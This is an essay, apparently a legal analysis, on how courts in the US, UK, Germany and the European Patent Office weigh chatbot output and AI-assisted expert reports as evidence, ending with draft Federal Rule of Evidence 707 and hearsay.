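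Hughes regards dating a model's knowledge as the main difficulty, since companies do not always disclose when a model's training data ends and do not offer answers limited to what people knew on a chosen date. In *Generative AI and the Problem-Solution Approach*, Gierse, Buchheim and colleagues suggest using an archived copy of an open model, which anyone can download and keep. Meta released Llama 2 in 2023, for example, so a party to a dispute over a patent filed after that could put questions to an archived copy. Without web access, the copy's answers could not draw on anything published after the model's release.

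This would not have helped either company, because Rieter applied for its patent in 2016 and SEW-Eurodrive in 2017, years before ChatGPT was released. Patents last up to 20 years, so many disputes in the 2030s will concern dates for which no archived chatbot exists.

Even with a suitable archived model, the parties would have to agree on how to question it. Gierse and colleagues focus mainly on whether an invention was obvious. A party might try to test this by giving the model the technical problem and seeing whether it proposes the same solution. The result would be hard to interpret because the model's answers vary between runs. If it proposes the invention once in 50 attempts, the challenger will argue that the solution was within reach, and the owner will argue that the model missed it 49 times. Someone would have to decide how many runs are enough, what proportion must succeed, who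 carries them out and whether anyone may rephrase the question.

Gierse and colleagues also identify a hindsight problem. Patent lawyers formulate the technical problem only after comparing the invention with what came before, so nobody could have asked the model that exact question at the time. An archived model's training data excludes later knowledge, but the lawyer can reintroduce it through the prompt. A more basic legal objection is that an invention is judged against what was public before the relevant date, and an answer that a model could have given but never did was not public.

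### ChatGPT on how to search for documents

A British tribunal reached a similar result by comparing the chatbot with an expert witness. *Oakley v Information Commissioner* (2024) concerned a freedom of information request to the Department for Work and Pensions, and one issue was whether the department had searched its records properly. The evidence included ChatGPT's account of how the department should have searched. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the First-tier Tribunal gave this account little weight because it had no evidence about the sources ChatGPT had used and no explanation of its method. The tribunal observed that an expert would have to explain their expertise, sources and method before their evidence could carry weight. It found the department's enquiries and search terms reasonable on the whole.

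The tribunal considered the answer rather than excluding it, but found little in it to rely on. Its reasoning differed from the EPO's: the board's main objection in the spinning-machine case was that ChatGPT was the wrong kind of reader, while the problem in *Oakley* was that nobody could explain how ChatGPT had produced its answer. The prompt would not have explained this, and asking ChatGPT for its reasons would have generated more text of uncertain reliability.

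Whether a search was adequate depends on how the organisation keeps its records, who might hold the information and what staff call it. A chatbot's general advice about searching has little bearing on that question unless the user supplies these details, and a requester outside the department may not know them.

*Oakley* has already influenced a later First-tier Tribunal case about a request to the Cabinet Office, in which the requester relied on evidence from AI searches. The law firm Ashurst reports that the tribunal cited *Oakley* and again gave the evidence little weight, because no one had explained the tool's sources or method. The tribunal also accepted that the Cabinet Office neither had nor used AI tools, and so could not search its records as the requester envisaged.

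In *Heppner*, Judge Rakoff gave some weight to Claude's statement that it was not a lawyer. The issue was whether the defendant had sought legal advice from Claude, and how Claude responds to requests for such advice has some bearing on that, so Rakoff did not need to treat Claude as a reliable authority on anything else.

### Encyclopaedias and search engines

Some of the objections in these cases apply equally to everyday sources. Encyclopaedias contain mistakes. A general dictionary is not a specialist source on spinning machines, and its editors do not list every text they consulted before defining a word. Search engine companies keep their ranking methods secret. If the possibility of error or an undisclosed method were enough to disqualify a source, tribunals would have to reject these sources too.

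Encyclopaedias and chatbots both change over time, but an encyclopaedia's earlier text is easier to recover. Printed editions are dated, and Wikipedia keeps old versions of its articles, so a party can retrieve the text from a particular day. Once a company has replaced a chatbot's model, the parties may have no way to query the old one.

Search results, like chatbot answers, depend on what the user types. Someone who searches for "heater safe overnight" will see different results from someone who searches for "heater fire overnight". But the search only selects from existing pages, and each page reads much the same whoever finds it. The other side can open the page, see who wrote it and ask whether the writer had an interest in the dispute. A chatbot composes a new text for each question, so a litigant's wording can affect the content of the source as well as which source appears.

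Another advantage of an encyclopaedia entry is that its author usually wrote it before the dispute, without knowing which side would cite it. ChatGPT produced its answers only when Rieter asked for them. In this respect they resemble a report that a party commissions for a lawsuit, except that no author can defend them at the hearing.

A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, while two people who open the same edition of a reference book at the same page will read the same words. Invented references are also a particular problem with chatbots. A board would not normally ask whether a book cited in an engineering handbook exists, but the board in the Copilot case thought it had to ask this about the chatbot's references.

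Search engines now often place an AI-written summary above the links, so a party who prints the results page may be offering a chatbot statement without realising it. The summary may also change the next time someone runs the same search. The pages linked below it are usually better evidence.

### Using the answer to find better evidence

Someone who needs to prove a fact can still use a chatbot to find sources. Hughes points out that many AI tools now give citations that a reader can check. The user has to open each source and confirm that it exists, supports the point and dates from the right period. They can then put the source before the tribunal, and it does not matter how they found it.

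Rieter could have asked ChatGPT for handbooks on magnetic bearings published before its 2016 application and looked up how they used *Lageregelung*. SEW-Eurodrive needed to decide what it meant by safety before it asked anything, and could then have looked for a technical standard or failure statistics that compared the two kinds of chip on that measure. In either case, the chatbot's answer would have been unnecessary, because the company could cite the source if it supported the point, and the answer would not have helped if it didn't.

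A leading prompt does less damage when the user is looking for sources, but it can still produce a one-sided selection. If the landlord in the heater example asks for test reports showing that the heater is safe to leave on overnight, a chatbot may list two favourable reports and omit three unfavourable ones. The two reports are genuine, so the tenant can read them, criticise their methods and look for the other three, none of which is possible with a bare statement that the heater is safe.

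This approach takes time and sometimes money, which is a serious problem for people without lawyers. A person challenging a government department may not be able to afford an expert on record-keeping, but can use a chatbot to prepare questions at little or no cost. A requester like the one in *Oakley* could ask the chatbot where a department might keep the information and what search terms might find it, then ask the department whether it had looked there and used those terms. The department's answers would be evidence from people who know the records, and nobody would have to decide whether the chatbot was reliable.

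## Judging an expert witness who used a chatbot

An expert witness can give the account of an answer's sources and method that the tribunal in *Oakley* found missing. The other side can also cross-examine an expert, but not a chatbot. Neither the account nor cross-examination helps much if the expert took a figure from a chatbot and does not know how the chatbot arrived at it.

### The damages calculation in *Matter of Weber*

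In *Matter of Weber* (2024), Judge Jonathan Schopf of the Surrogate's Court of Saratoga County, New York, heard a dispute over a family trust. Susan Weber managed the trust for her nephew Owen. Its assets included a holiday property on Cat Island in the Bahamas, which she sold for $485,000 in January 2022. Owen argued that she should have sold it years earlier and invested the money, and he hired Charles Ranson to calculate the loss. Ranson assumed that a sale in 2004 would have brought in $250,000 after costs and that the trust would have put the money into the Vanguard Balanced Index Fund.

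Ranson wrote his damages report midway through the hearing and used Microsoft Copilot to cross-check the calculations. In his testimony he could not recall his prompt, name the sources Copilot had used or explain how it worked. Nobody established whether Copilot had allowed for tax or the fund's fees.

Schopf then tried Copilot. On a court computer, he asked what $250,000 invested in the fund on 31 December 2004 would have been worth on 31 January 2021. Copilot gave $949,070.97, which differed from Ranson's figure. The same question on two other court computers produced $948,209.63 and a little over $951,000. Schopf accepted that the differences were not large, but wrote that "the fact there are variations at all" cast doubt on Copilot as a source of court evidence.

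Ranson's use of a chatbot did not decide the case. Schopf had already found that Susan Weber had not breached her duties, so there was no loss to calculate. He had also rejected Ranson's figures for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. Ranson had calculated damages from a date more than three years before the trust owned the property, did not know the difference between two standard measures of damages, and had left out the $485,000 from the actual sale. Ranson conceded that the industry standard was a fuller analysis, which he had not done because it cost too much.

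Schopf nevertheless ruled that a lawyer must disclose the use of AI before introducing evidence that an AI system has generated, and that the evidence should go through a *Frye* hearing on whether the relevant field generally accepts the method. Ranson had insisted that his field accepts Copilot for drafting expert reports, but could not name a publication that supported him. Schopf contrasted this with *People v. Wakefield*, in which New York's highest court allowed AI-assisted DNA analysis after a hearing where experts explained the formulas and the peer-reviewed research.

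The rule's scope is unclear. Schopf applied it only to evidence that AI generates, not to material that people prepare with AI's help. Ranson had used Copilot to check his calculations, so his report may fall outside the rule. *Weber* is also a trial-level decision, so it does not bind other judges.

### What the three totals show

The highest and lowest totals differ by about $2,800, or 0.3%. Over the 16 years and one month in Schopf's question, that is the difference between 8.66% and 8.64% annual growth, which could come from rounding. A gap that small would hardly affect an award of damages. Ranson's guess at the closing costs of a sale was $18,070 below what the trust paid in 2022, an error more than six times as large.

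The variation in Copilot's totals still supports part of Schopf's doubt. Given the fund's returns and a rule for treating fees, the question has one correct answer, and a spreadsheet will give it every time. At most one of Copilot's totals could be exactly right, although it stated at least two to the cent. Copilot was evidently not running the same calculation on the same figures each time, and nobody in the courtroom could say what it was doing instead.

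But repeating the question is a poor test of accuracy because it cannot reveal an error that all the answers share. If Copilot had overstated the fund's annual return by one percentage point each time, every total would have been about $130,000 too high, and the three would still have agreed to within 0.3%. To find such an error, someone would have had to calculate the total from the fund's published returns, and Schopf reported no such check.

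The three runs also reveal little about Ranson's figure, because he may have asked Copilot a different question.

### Whether AI needs its own disclosure rule

The law professor Eric Goldman criticised the decision for "AI exceptionalism" in *Expert Witness Used Generative AI to Prepare His Report*, a post on his blog. Experts already have to explain their methods. If they calculate returns in a spreadsheet, they should hand it over so that the other side can check the assumptions, and Goldman thought they should hand over their chatbot queries for the same reason. He thought a general reminder to experts to "show their work" would have been enough.

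Courts have applied the ordinary rules to similar problems. In a challenge to Maine's school vaccination requirements, the U.S. District Court for the District of Maine excluded an expert's report because a lawyer had written it. Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires the witness to prepare the report, and the same reasoning could apply to one that a chatbot wrote.

Goldman's view gained further support in November 2026 from *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell Oil*, the Connecticut case in which a magistrate judge had ordered disclosure of an expert's prompts. The expert, Harvard historian of science Naomi Oreskes, had described using "AI as a sieve" to find relevant documents. Her research assistant ran the searches with GPT-4o. District Judge Vernon Oliver upheld the order and gave a second reason, according to Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became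 Required Disclosures* (2026). Rule 26 requires an expert's report to state "the basis" for each opinion, and Oliver held that this includes the prompts that determined which documents she reviewed. On this reading, the duty to disclose prompts arises when the expert serves the report, whether or not the other side asks about AI.

The Foundation had argued that an agreement between the parties protecting experts' "notes, drafts, or communications" also covered prompts. Mayer Brown's *Court Orders Disclosure of Expert Witness's AI Prompts* (2026) explains that the magistrate judge found the agreement too unclear to support that reading. Mayer Brown considers the precedent for the order thin and warns of demands for every query an expert ever typed. Lawyers have long used keyword searches to narrow down documents, and anyone who repeats one on the same files gets the same results. A prompt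 can look like a longer keyword search, but a language model may select different documents when the prompt is repeated.

The same case also supplies the best reply to Goldman, which is that a prompt nobody saved may be lost, while an expert's spreadsheet usually stays on file until someone asks for it. Oreskes's assistant had not kept a complete log of the prompts and outputs, according to The Initial Report's *When an Expert Team Used AI to Search Case Documents* (2026). The Foundation objected that the order required it to produce material that does not exist, E&E News's *Climate lawsuit hints at how courts may treat AI* reported. It has until 18 December 2026 to comply, and if a diligent search finds nothing more, the order lets it say so in a signed response.

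The other side may also have no reason to ask whether an expert used a chatbot. *How Unchecked AI Exposes Expert Opinions To Exclusion* (Dyer, Karim and Park, 2025) describes *Khoury v. Intermountain Health Care*, a federal case in Utah about medical billing, in which even the plaintiffs who had hired the expert did not know that he had drafted his report with ChatGPT. His use of it came out at his deposition, along with many misquotations and wrong references. The plaintiffs tried to replace him, but the case was dismissed before the court ruled on the request.

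These cases are a good reason to tell experts at the outset that they must disclose their use of AI and keep the prompts, but they do not justify a *Frye* hearing every time an expert uses it. In *Weber*, a hearing on whether trust specialists accept Copilot would have cost far more than repeating the calculation in a spreadsheet, and would have left the court less certain of the answer.

### A chatbot as a second opinion

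*Ferlito v. Harbor Freight Tools USA, Inc.* (2025) concerned a splitting maul, a heavy axe for splitting wood. Joseph Ferlito was hanging it up when its head came off and injured his nose and left eye. His expert, Mark Lehnert, wrote in his report that the manufacturer should have secured the head with a metal pin as well as adhesive. Lehnert asked ChatGPT for the best way to attach a hammer head to a handle only after finishing the report, and the answer agreed with him. Harbor Freight argued that his use of ChatGPT made his opinion unreliable.

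Judge Gary Brown of the federal court for the Eastern District of New York let Lehnert testify. Lehnert had no engineering degree, but he had decades of experience in joining different materials. He had not tested his design, but other mauls on the market already used such a pin, which was enough under earlier cases. He testified that he was "quite amazed" that ChatGPT's answer agreed with his opinion, and that he had not relied on it. Brown saw "little risk" that using ChatGPT had impaired Lehnert's judgment.

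Ranson also said he had used a chatbot only as a check, so when each man used the chatbot does not fully explain why the courts treated them differently. Apart from ChatGPT, Lehnert could rely on his experience and the competing products, while Ranson's own calculation started in the wrong year and ignored the proceeds of the sale.

The ruling does not make ChatGPT's agreement good evidence for the pin. Lehnert asked about hammers, and there is no sign that an unfavourable answer would have changed his report. If it would not have, the check has little value. If Lehnert told the jury that ChatGPT agreed with him, he would be using it as a second expert whom nobody could cross-examine. *EDNY Allows Expert’s Use of ChatGPT to Confirm Alternative Design* (Cooper, Harmon and Donato, 2025) connects the case with the discussions that produced draft Rule 707, which concerns machine output that no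 expert presents.

### Invented references

An expert can have sound reasons for an opinion and still lose the court's trust because of how a chatbot presented them. *Kohls v. Ellison*, decided by the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota in January 2025, concerned a state law against election deepfakes. Minnesota's attorney general defended the law with a declaration by Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor of communication. The declaration cited two nonexistent articles and gave the wrong authors for a third.

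Hancock had used GPT-4o to help with a first draft. Law360's *4 Do's And Don'ts For Trial Lawyers Using Generative AI* (2025) explains that he had typed "[cite]" into his prompts to remind himself to add references later, and the model inserted invented ones. He already knew the points were sound, and he had meant to cite his own work for one of them.

Judge Laura Provinzino accepted that this was an honest mistake and that the points might be correct. She excluded the declaration anyway because Hancock had signed it under penalty of perjury, and she wrote that the fake sources had shattered his credibility. She noted that he normally used software to check references in his academic articles but had not done so for the court. The case was at an early stage, so she did not apply the full *Daubert* test, and her ruling is mainly about whether a court can trust a sworn document. She suggested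 that lawyers may now need to ask their witnesses whether they used AI and how they checked the results.

Other courts have been more lenient. In *Concord*, the song-lyrics case, Anthropic's lawyers used Claude to format a reference in their expert's declaration, and Claude supplied the wrong title and authors. Dyer and colleagues report that the court struck out only the paragraph containing the reference, because the reference linked to a real article. They add that the court said the error undermined the credibility of the whole declaration.

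The Volokh Conspiracy's *Expert Report Admitted Despite AI Hallucinations in Citations* (2025) describes a more lenient ruling in litigation over the drug valsartan. Thomas Vanaskie, a retired judge appointed to assist the court, allowed testimony from an expert named Sawyer who had cited ten false references, because the testimony otherwise rested on a reliable scientific method. The defence could question Sawyer about the references at trial and perhaps recover some of its costs.

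The parties disagreed about how much the references mattered. The plaintiffs said the references mostly supported two pages of general background. The defendants replied that Sawyer had copied wording from the fake sources and had testified that he had read them. If the defendants were right, Sawyer's conduct was worse than Hancock's, because Hancock admitted the problem once the other side pointed it out. The district judge never resolved the dispute because she ruled for the defendant on other grounds.

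In August 2026 the federal court in Tacoma took the stricter view in *LeDouxx v. Outliers*, holding that several invented references made an expert's opinions inherently unreliable under Rule 702 (NWSidebar, *Federal Court Excludes Expert for AI 'Hallucinated' Citations*, 2026). The plaintiff's lawyer had earlier conceded that she had helped prepare the expert reports with two AI tools she did not understand. Without the expert, the plaintiff had too little evidence to reach trial, so the court dismissed the case.

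A single invented reference in a background paragraph is little reason to doubt measurements the expert took personally. It matters much more if the opinion is based on published research, because the court then has to trust that the expert has read that research.

### Reports that a chatbot drafted

The plaintiffs in the Watson Grinding case claimed that ChatGPT had produced more than 80% of the 3M expert's report, according to CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial*. The prompts are more damaging than the percentage, because an engineer who had inspected the gas detectors and reached a view could let a chatbot draft most of the prose without changing the opinion. Koebler recounts that this expert asked for a report "defending the standard of care at 3M" and specified the share of the blame it should find. A report written to those instructions would favour 3M whatever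 had happened at the factory. Juries rarely give reasons, so the jury's 30% finding does not show how much the prompts influenced the jurors.

In Germany, where the court usually appoints the expert, a judge can respond by refusing to pay. Heise online's *Court cancels fee* reports that in November 2025 the Darmstadt Regional Court refused to pay a professor of oral and maxillofacial surgery who had billed €2,374.50. The court concluded that AI had generated essential parts of his report. He had not disclosed this, and when the judges asked, he answered only that he took overall responsibility.

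The judges relied partly on style, such as a long run of simple sentences with identical openings. This is weak evidence, since plenty of people write that way. A better clue was a stray half-sentence that read like a leftover from a prompt. It confirmed that the report would take account of an engineer's preliminary work. The report also named the professor, with his full address, as the recipient of the court's order.

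The court cut the fee to zero because German law requires court experts to do the work personally, and an expert who hands over a significant part of it without saying so loses the right to payment. The professor had also apparently not examined the plaintiff, and the report mentioned an accident that had never happened, which would have been serious faults whoever wrote the text. The court thought that a page and a half of substance would have justified at most four hours' pay anyway. As of June 2026 the decision was not yet final.

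That month the German chambers of industry and commerce published guidance for court experts, DIHK's *Handreichung an öffentlich bestellte und vereidigte Sachverständige zur Nutzung von Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2026). The chambers tell experts to make the technical assessment themselves and to use AI only for minor tasks such as spell-checking. But they also advise experts to give the AI a role, proceed step by step and check its sources, which suggests that they expect experts to use it for more than minor tasks. Under the guidance, experts who use AI should disclose the tool and its web address, the date, the prompt, the information they entered, the results and how they checked them.

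### Defending the opinion without the chatbot

Most of these decisions fit a working test of whether the expert could still defend the opinion without the chatbot's contribution. Suppose the landlord's engineer in the heater example runs the heater overnight, records the temperatures and asks a chatbot to improve the wording of the report. The measurements still support the opinion, and the engineer mainly needs to disclose using the chatbot and check that the new wording is accurate. If the engineer instead asks a chatbot whether the heater is safe and adopts the answer, the opinion has no other support.

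Selecting documents falls between these two. Suppose the engineer has a chatbot pick out the reports of overheating from 2,000 customer complaints, and it finds 40. The engineer can read those 40 and defend any conclusion about what they contain. A claim that overheating is rare also depends on the 1,960 complaints the chatbot rejected. If the engineer read a random 200 of those and none mentioned overheating, the chatbot could still have missed nearly 30 relevant complaints, at the usual 95% confidence level. To support a stronger claim, the engineer would have to read more of the rejected complaints.

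When an opinion does depend on the chatbot, the other side needs enough information to repeat and challenge that part of the work. The German list is a good start, but it omits items that any usable record of a chat needs, such as the model version and the discarded attempts. If an assistant typed the prompts, as in Oreskes's case, the assistant has to keep the record.

Disclosure alone does not make the method reliable. In *Jackson v. NuVasive*, a patent case in Delaware that Dyer and colleagues discuss, a damages expert used two commercial tools to score the importance of patents. He could not explain how one of them calculated its scores. He understood the other, but had given equal weight to each of its factors, including the number of inventors, without explaining how those factors related to a patent's value. The court found his use of both tools unreliable and excluded his testimony.

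Sometimes an expert cannot leave a language model out of the analysis because it is the testing tool. In a copyright case in San Francisco, an expert for a group of authors used a language model to test whether another AI model had memorised their works. The defendants accused him of prompting ChatGPT and "parroting" its outputs, according to Mealey's *Witness's Reliance On AI Means He Can't Be An Expert* (2026). The plaintiffs replied that using a language model for testing was no reason to exclude him, according to a later report, Mealey's *Authors* (2026).

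An expert who used a chatbot can defend it by testing it on examples with known answers. He could give it some passages that copy an author's text and others that do not, and count how often it classifies them correctly. This would give the court an error rate to consider under *Daubert*, and the other side could repeat the test with its own passages.

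## Offering chatbot output without an expert: hearsay and draft Rule 707

Rule 702 applies to witnesses who give expert opinions, so a party may be able to avoid it by calling a witness who claims no expertise. In an article abstract reproduced in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin argues that US evidence rules contain no clear bar to a witness, such as a police officer or the victim, telling the jury that ChatGPT had named the defendant as the culprit.

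Suppose a bank manager finds that cash went missing on ten days. She uploads the tellers' shift records to ChatGPT and asks which teller took the money, and it answers "Most likely Reed". At Reed's federal trial for embezzlement, the prosecutor asks her what ChatGPT answered. Rule 602 requires witnesses to have personal knowledge, and she knows what appeared on her screen. Rule 701 limits the opinions a non-expert can give, but she is reporting ChatGPT's answer rather than her own opinion. The judge could exclude the answer under Rule 403 if its risk of misleading the jury substantially outweighed its value as evidence, but that decision is discretionary, and another judge might let the answer in.

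### Human statements inside machine output

If a colleague had told the manager that Reed took the money, the hearsay rule would normally stop her from repeating it in court. The rule doesn't clearly stop her from repeating ChatGPT's answer, because Rule 801 covers only a person's assertions. Exempting machines makes sense for a breathalyser, because it has one function and a technician can check it against a sample of known strength. But ChatGPT's answer is an accusation in plain English, and nobody has done a similar check of ChatGPT's accuracy in making such accusations.

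Machine output can also contain human statements. In *Malia LLC v. State Farm*, a 2025 case in a federal court in Tennessee, a policyholder sued an insurer for refusing a claim. The insurer relied on a wind report from a system that combined storm models with AI, radar data and "real-world observations", according to internetcases' *Can generative AI turn hearsay into admissible evidence?* The policyholder objected that the report was hearsay. Radar data is not anyone's assertion, but a person's note that gusts had reached 60 miles an hour would be. If the observations included such a note, the hearsay rule should still apply to it after software incorporated it into a report.

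Chatbots make such statements harder to spot because they reword what they find. If ChatGPT had searched the web and found a post by a former colleague accusing Reed, it could have based its answer on that post without mentioning it. The jury would then hear the accusation without learning who had made it or whether that person had a grudge.

English criminal law addresses this problem in section 129 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003. If a machine's statement of fact depends on information that a person supplied, a party must prove the information was accurate before using the statement as evidence. HKU Law's *Shilun Zhou on Whether chatbot-generated opinion can be trusted* (2026) introduces an article that applies the Act's hearsay rule to chatbot opinions. Section 129 would suit the shift records, because the bank can prove they are accurate. It is harder to apply to a model's training data,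 since nobody could prove the accuracy of every text that might have influenced an answer.

### Why Rule 901(b)(9) is a weak check

To authenticate a system's output under Rule 901(b)(9), a party must show that the system "produces an accurate result", but this showing only has to meet the same low standard as any other authentication.

In papers for its May meeting, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) discussed how little this can require. In *United States v. Gafford* (2025), a woman suspected that someone was taking her mail. As a test, she mailed an Apple AirTag, a small tracking device, to her brother, and it arrived. She then mailed it to herself and traced it to Gafford's home. Gafford objected that she could not explain how the device worked, but a federal appeals court held that her testimony was enough under Rule 901(b)(9).

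The result seems fair for an AirTag, which does one thing, so a successful test is some reason to trust it the next time. The same reasoning fails for a chatbot. If the bank manager testified that ChatGPT had correctly told her the capital of France, that would be no reason to trust what it said about Reed.

Some judges demand more proof. In *United States v. Gogic*, a drug-trafficking case in New York, prosecutors offered spreadsheets of intercepted messages. The defence said AI had probably helped create the spreadsheets. The prosecutors had only a general certificate that the files were copies of data European police had collected. The judge found this insufficient without further proof of accuracy, such as testimony from someone with personal knowledge. Daniel Capra, a law professor and the committee's reporter, thinks relying on such rulings is risky because authentication rules are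 not designed to test reliability.

### The August 2025 draft and its critics

To close the gap, the committee drafted Rule 707 instead of amending Rule 702, which covers experts of every kind and had been revised in 2023. The draft it released in August 2025 applied to "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert and that would fall under Rule 702 if a witness testified to it. This evidence would have to meet the same four requirements as an expert's opinion. The draft exempted the output of simple scientific instruments, as Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* notes.

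The committee's chair, Judge Jesse Furman, said of the draft rule, "We don't know whether this should be ultimately approved," according to Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary to Get Public Feedback on Draft AI Evidence Rule*. The reaction was mixed, and several of the five witnesses at the first hearing raised concerns, according to Bloomberg Law's *Draft Courts Rule on AI-Created Evidence Draws Lawyers’ Scrutiny* (2026).

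A few commenters called the rule premature because they saw no problem yet. Many others, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association, replied that parties already offer AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. Capra's examples give this reply some support, but none involves a chatbot. Besides *Gafford* and *Gogic*, he cites *Gatlin v. Welle*, in which a man sued the St. Louis police after they arrested and jailed him largely because of a false facial recognition match. The officers had no training in the software. This serious harm came from an arrest, but Rule 707 would govern only evidence offered in court. For chatbots, the argument for a rule rests mainly on how easily someone like the bank manager could offer a chatbot's answer as evidence.

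LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association opposed the rule as redundant. Capra agrees that courts apply Rule 702 well when an expert relies on AI, but he argues that a party without an expert should have to show that the AI is reliable, just as an expert must. The American College of Trial Lawyers' *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* supports the rule because AI output often functions like expert testimony. Capra has the better argument, because Rule 702 does not clearly apply to the bank manager and Rule 403 leaves the outcome to each judge's discretion.

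Some lawyers reject the comparison with experts. Becker's *Public Comment Proposed Rule 707* (2026), which a Florida lawyer submitted in a personal capacity, argues that AI output is neither testimony nor human opinion. That description is fair, but jurors who hear "Most likely Reed" may well still treat it as an opinion from a knowledgeable source.

Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad, since so much ordinary evidence now comes from machines. They disagreed more sharply about whether a party should ever be able to offer AI output without an expert. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) argued that the draft would probably encourage unreliable evidence, because setting out how to proceed without an expert could look like an invitation to do so. Lawyers for Civil Justice (LCJ), a coalition of companies and defence lawyers, wanted the rule to create an expectation that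 such evidence comes in only through an expert, and wanted its text to list reliability factors such as validation and error rates.

Others thought good tests could replace an expert's explanation. In an article that Capra summarised for the committee, Neal Feigenson and Brian Carney repeat a question from a well-known AI textbook. Would you rather trust an experimental aircraft that has never flown but comes with a detailed explanation of why it is safe, or one that has made 100 safe flights but comes with no explanation?

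Most people would choose the second aircraft, but its record is reassuring only if the next flight resembles the first hundred. Another article in the same papers describes a system that learned to tell huskies from wolves by looking for snow, which tended to appear in the background of the husky pictures. The system would have passed any test that used similar pictures, but it could have failed when shown a picture of a wolf in snow.

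Critics also worried about the information judges and litigants would need. *Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026), a post on a University of Minnesota law journal's website, objects that judges would have to become experts on the reliability of training data. One comment in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) hearing papers asked whether OpenAI would have to hand over its training materials or source code. Like most people who rely on a ChatGPT answer, the bank manager has access to neither.

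### The May 2026 redraft

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules rewrote the rule in response. It now covers products of "artificial intelligence", defined, as in a 2020 act of Congress, as a machine-based system that can "make predictions, recommendations or decisions" for objectives that people set. The party offering the evidence must prove that it meets the four requirements, and will ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In "exceptional circumstances" a judge may accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The party must also give its opponent reasonable notice. The rule does not apply to facts that a court can accept without proof because nobody could reasonably dispute them.

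The redraft does not exempt simple scientific instruments, so the definition of AI has to exclude them. That definition may also exclude the tracker in *Gafford*, which is Capra's clearest example of the problem.

### Testing one ChatGPT answer

The redraft would apply to ChatGPT's answer about Reed because the answer is a prediction by an AI system, the prosecutor has no expert, and working out from shift records who stole money is a job for a forensic accountant. If ChatGPT had only found that Reed worked on nine of the ten days, the rule might not apply, because counting days takes no expertise. The prosecutor could then simply show the jury the records.

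Reed's lawyers would first have to receive reasonable notice. The judge would consider at a pretrial hearing whether the answer would help the jury. The answer would add little, because an accountant could walk the jurors through the same records and explain each inference.

The next requirement is sufficient facts or data. The manager asked which teller took the money and uploaded only the tellers' shifts. If supervisors could also open the tills, her question excluded them before ChatGPT began its analysis. In its draft note on the rule, the committee tells judges to consider whether the inputs are good enough, and gives training data as an example. Its list of factors does not mention prompts, although here the flaw in the prompt is much easier to find than one in the training data.

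The prosecutor would then have to prove that the method is reliable. One factor is whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case, so high scores on bar exams would not count. Someone would have to give the same version of ChatGPT the records from solved thefts and see how often it named the right person. If it did so in 45 of 60 cases, the 25% error rate would be far too high for identifying a criminal. The real rate could be even higher, because every solved case had a thief, while the bank's missing cash might be an accounting mistake.

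Under the note, judges should also consider what records the system keeps and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. If the manager saved the whole chat, Reed's lawyers could enter the same prompt and files 20 more times. If eleven answers named Reed and nine named another teller, the original answer would have almost no value. If all 20 named Reed, that would show only that ChatGPT was consistent, because every answer could share the same error, as with the totals in *Matter of Weber*.

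Other factors are whether anyone has independently evaluated the system and whether the opponent has access to it. Reed's lawyers can use ChatGPT, but they cannot inspect its training data, and OpenAI may have withdrawn the version the manager used.

The last requirement is that the method was reliably applied to the facts. Even good results in the solved cases would not carry over to the manager's output if the testers had used a neutral prompt and the manager a leading one.

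The prosecutor would ordinarily need an expert to explain all this, and no expert could fully explain why ChatGPT chose Reed. According to the note, a judge should usually exclude evidence from a process that nobody can explain, unless an expert can point to something like validation studies showing a low error rate. The prosecutor would do better to hire a forensic accountant to analyse the records than to offer ChatGPT's opinion.

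Under the redraft, the prosecutor would normally need an expert to persuade the judge to admit the answer, but could then offer it to the jury without calling that expert. Reed's lawyers would have to attack the answer in other ways. The note suggests that they could use inconsistent outputs, much as Rule 806 lets a party attack the credibility of an absent person whose hearsay the jury has heard.

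But inconsistency is weaker evidence against a chatbot than against a person. A person who gives two accounts of the same event may be lying, while a chatbot's second answer may differ only because of chance or a different prompt. The jury would therefore also need to know how many times Reed's lawyers had asked and whether they had used the manager's wording. The note recommends that the judge consider warning jurors that machine-generated evidence can be wrong and that they should not assume it is reliable.

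### Where the rule stands

The redraft differs enough from the August version that the committee would have to seek public comment again. In May 2026 the committee decided to hear from technology experts first. Overley (2026), in *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results*, called this a dramatic delay. According to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, the October symposium was meant to consider whether Rule 707 and a separate draft rule on deepfakes, Rule 901(c), were necessary at all.

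The committee met in Boston on 15 October. Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, describes a panel on deepfakes at which a policy lawyer from OpenAI doubted that any scientific method could detect AI images in future. Brinsa mentions no vote on Rule 707. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules project. Bellin writes that the proposed rule "did not survive its public comment period", which is true of the August text, but the committee had kept the redraft for further study.

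No court has to apply either version, and reviving the proposal would take years. A change to another evidence rule was published for comment alongside Rule 707 in August 2025 and can take effect in December 2027 at the earliest. On the same timetable, a draft published in August 2027 could not take effect before December 2029.

Draft Rule 901(c) would not cover the manager's chat in the meantime, because it concerns items that someone has used AI to fabricate, such as a fake recording, and the chat is a genuine record of what ChatGPT wrote. The committee has also held back that draft, partly because so few judges have encountered AI-fabricated evidence. International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake Evidence* (2026) reports that only 15 of 931 judges surveyed had faced a deepfake challenge.

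### Extending the hearsay rule to AI

Bellin proposes to expand the definition of hearsay to include statements by AI. The bank manager could then repeat ChatGPT's accusation in court only if an exception applied, as with an accusation made by a colleague. The committee objects that nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

This is not a strong objection. The hearsay rule applies to statements by people who have since died, even though they can't be cross-examined either. Courts exclude those statements unless an exception gives some reason to trust them, and they could treat a chatbot's answers the same way.

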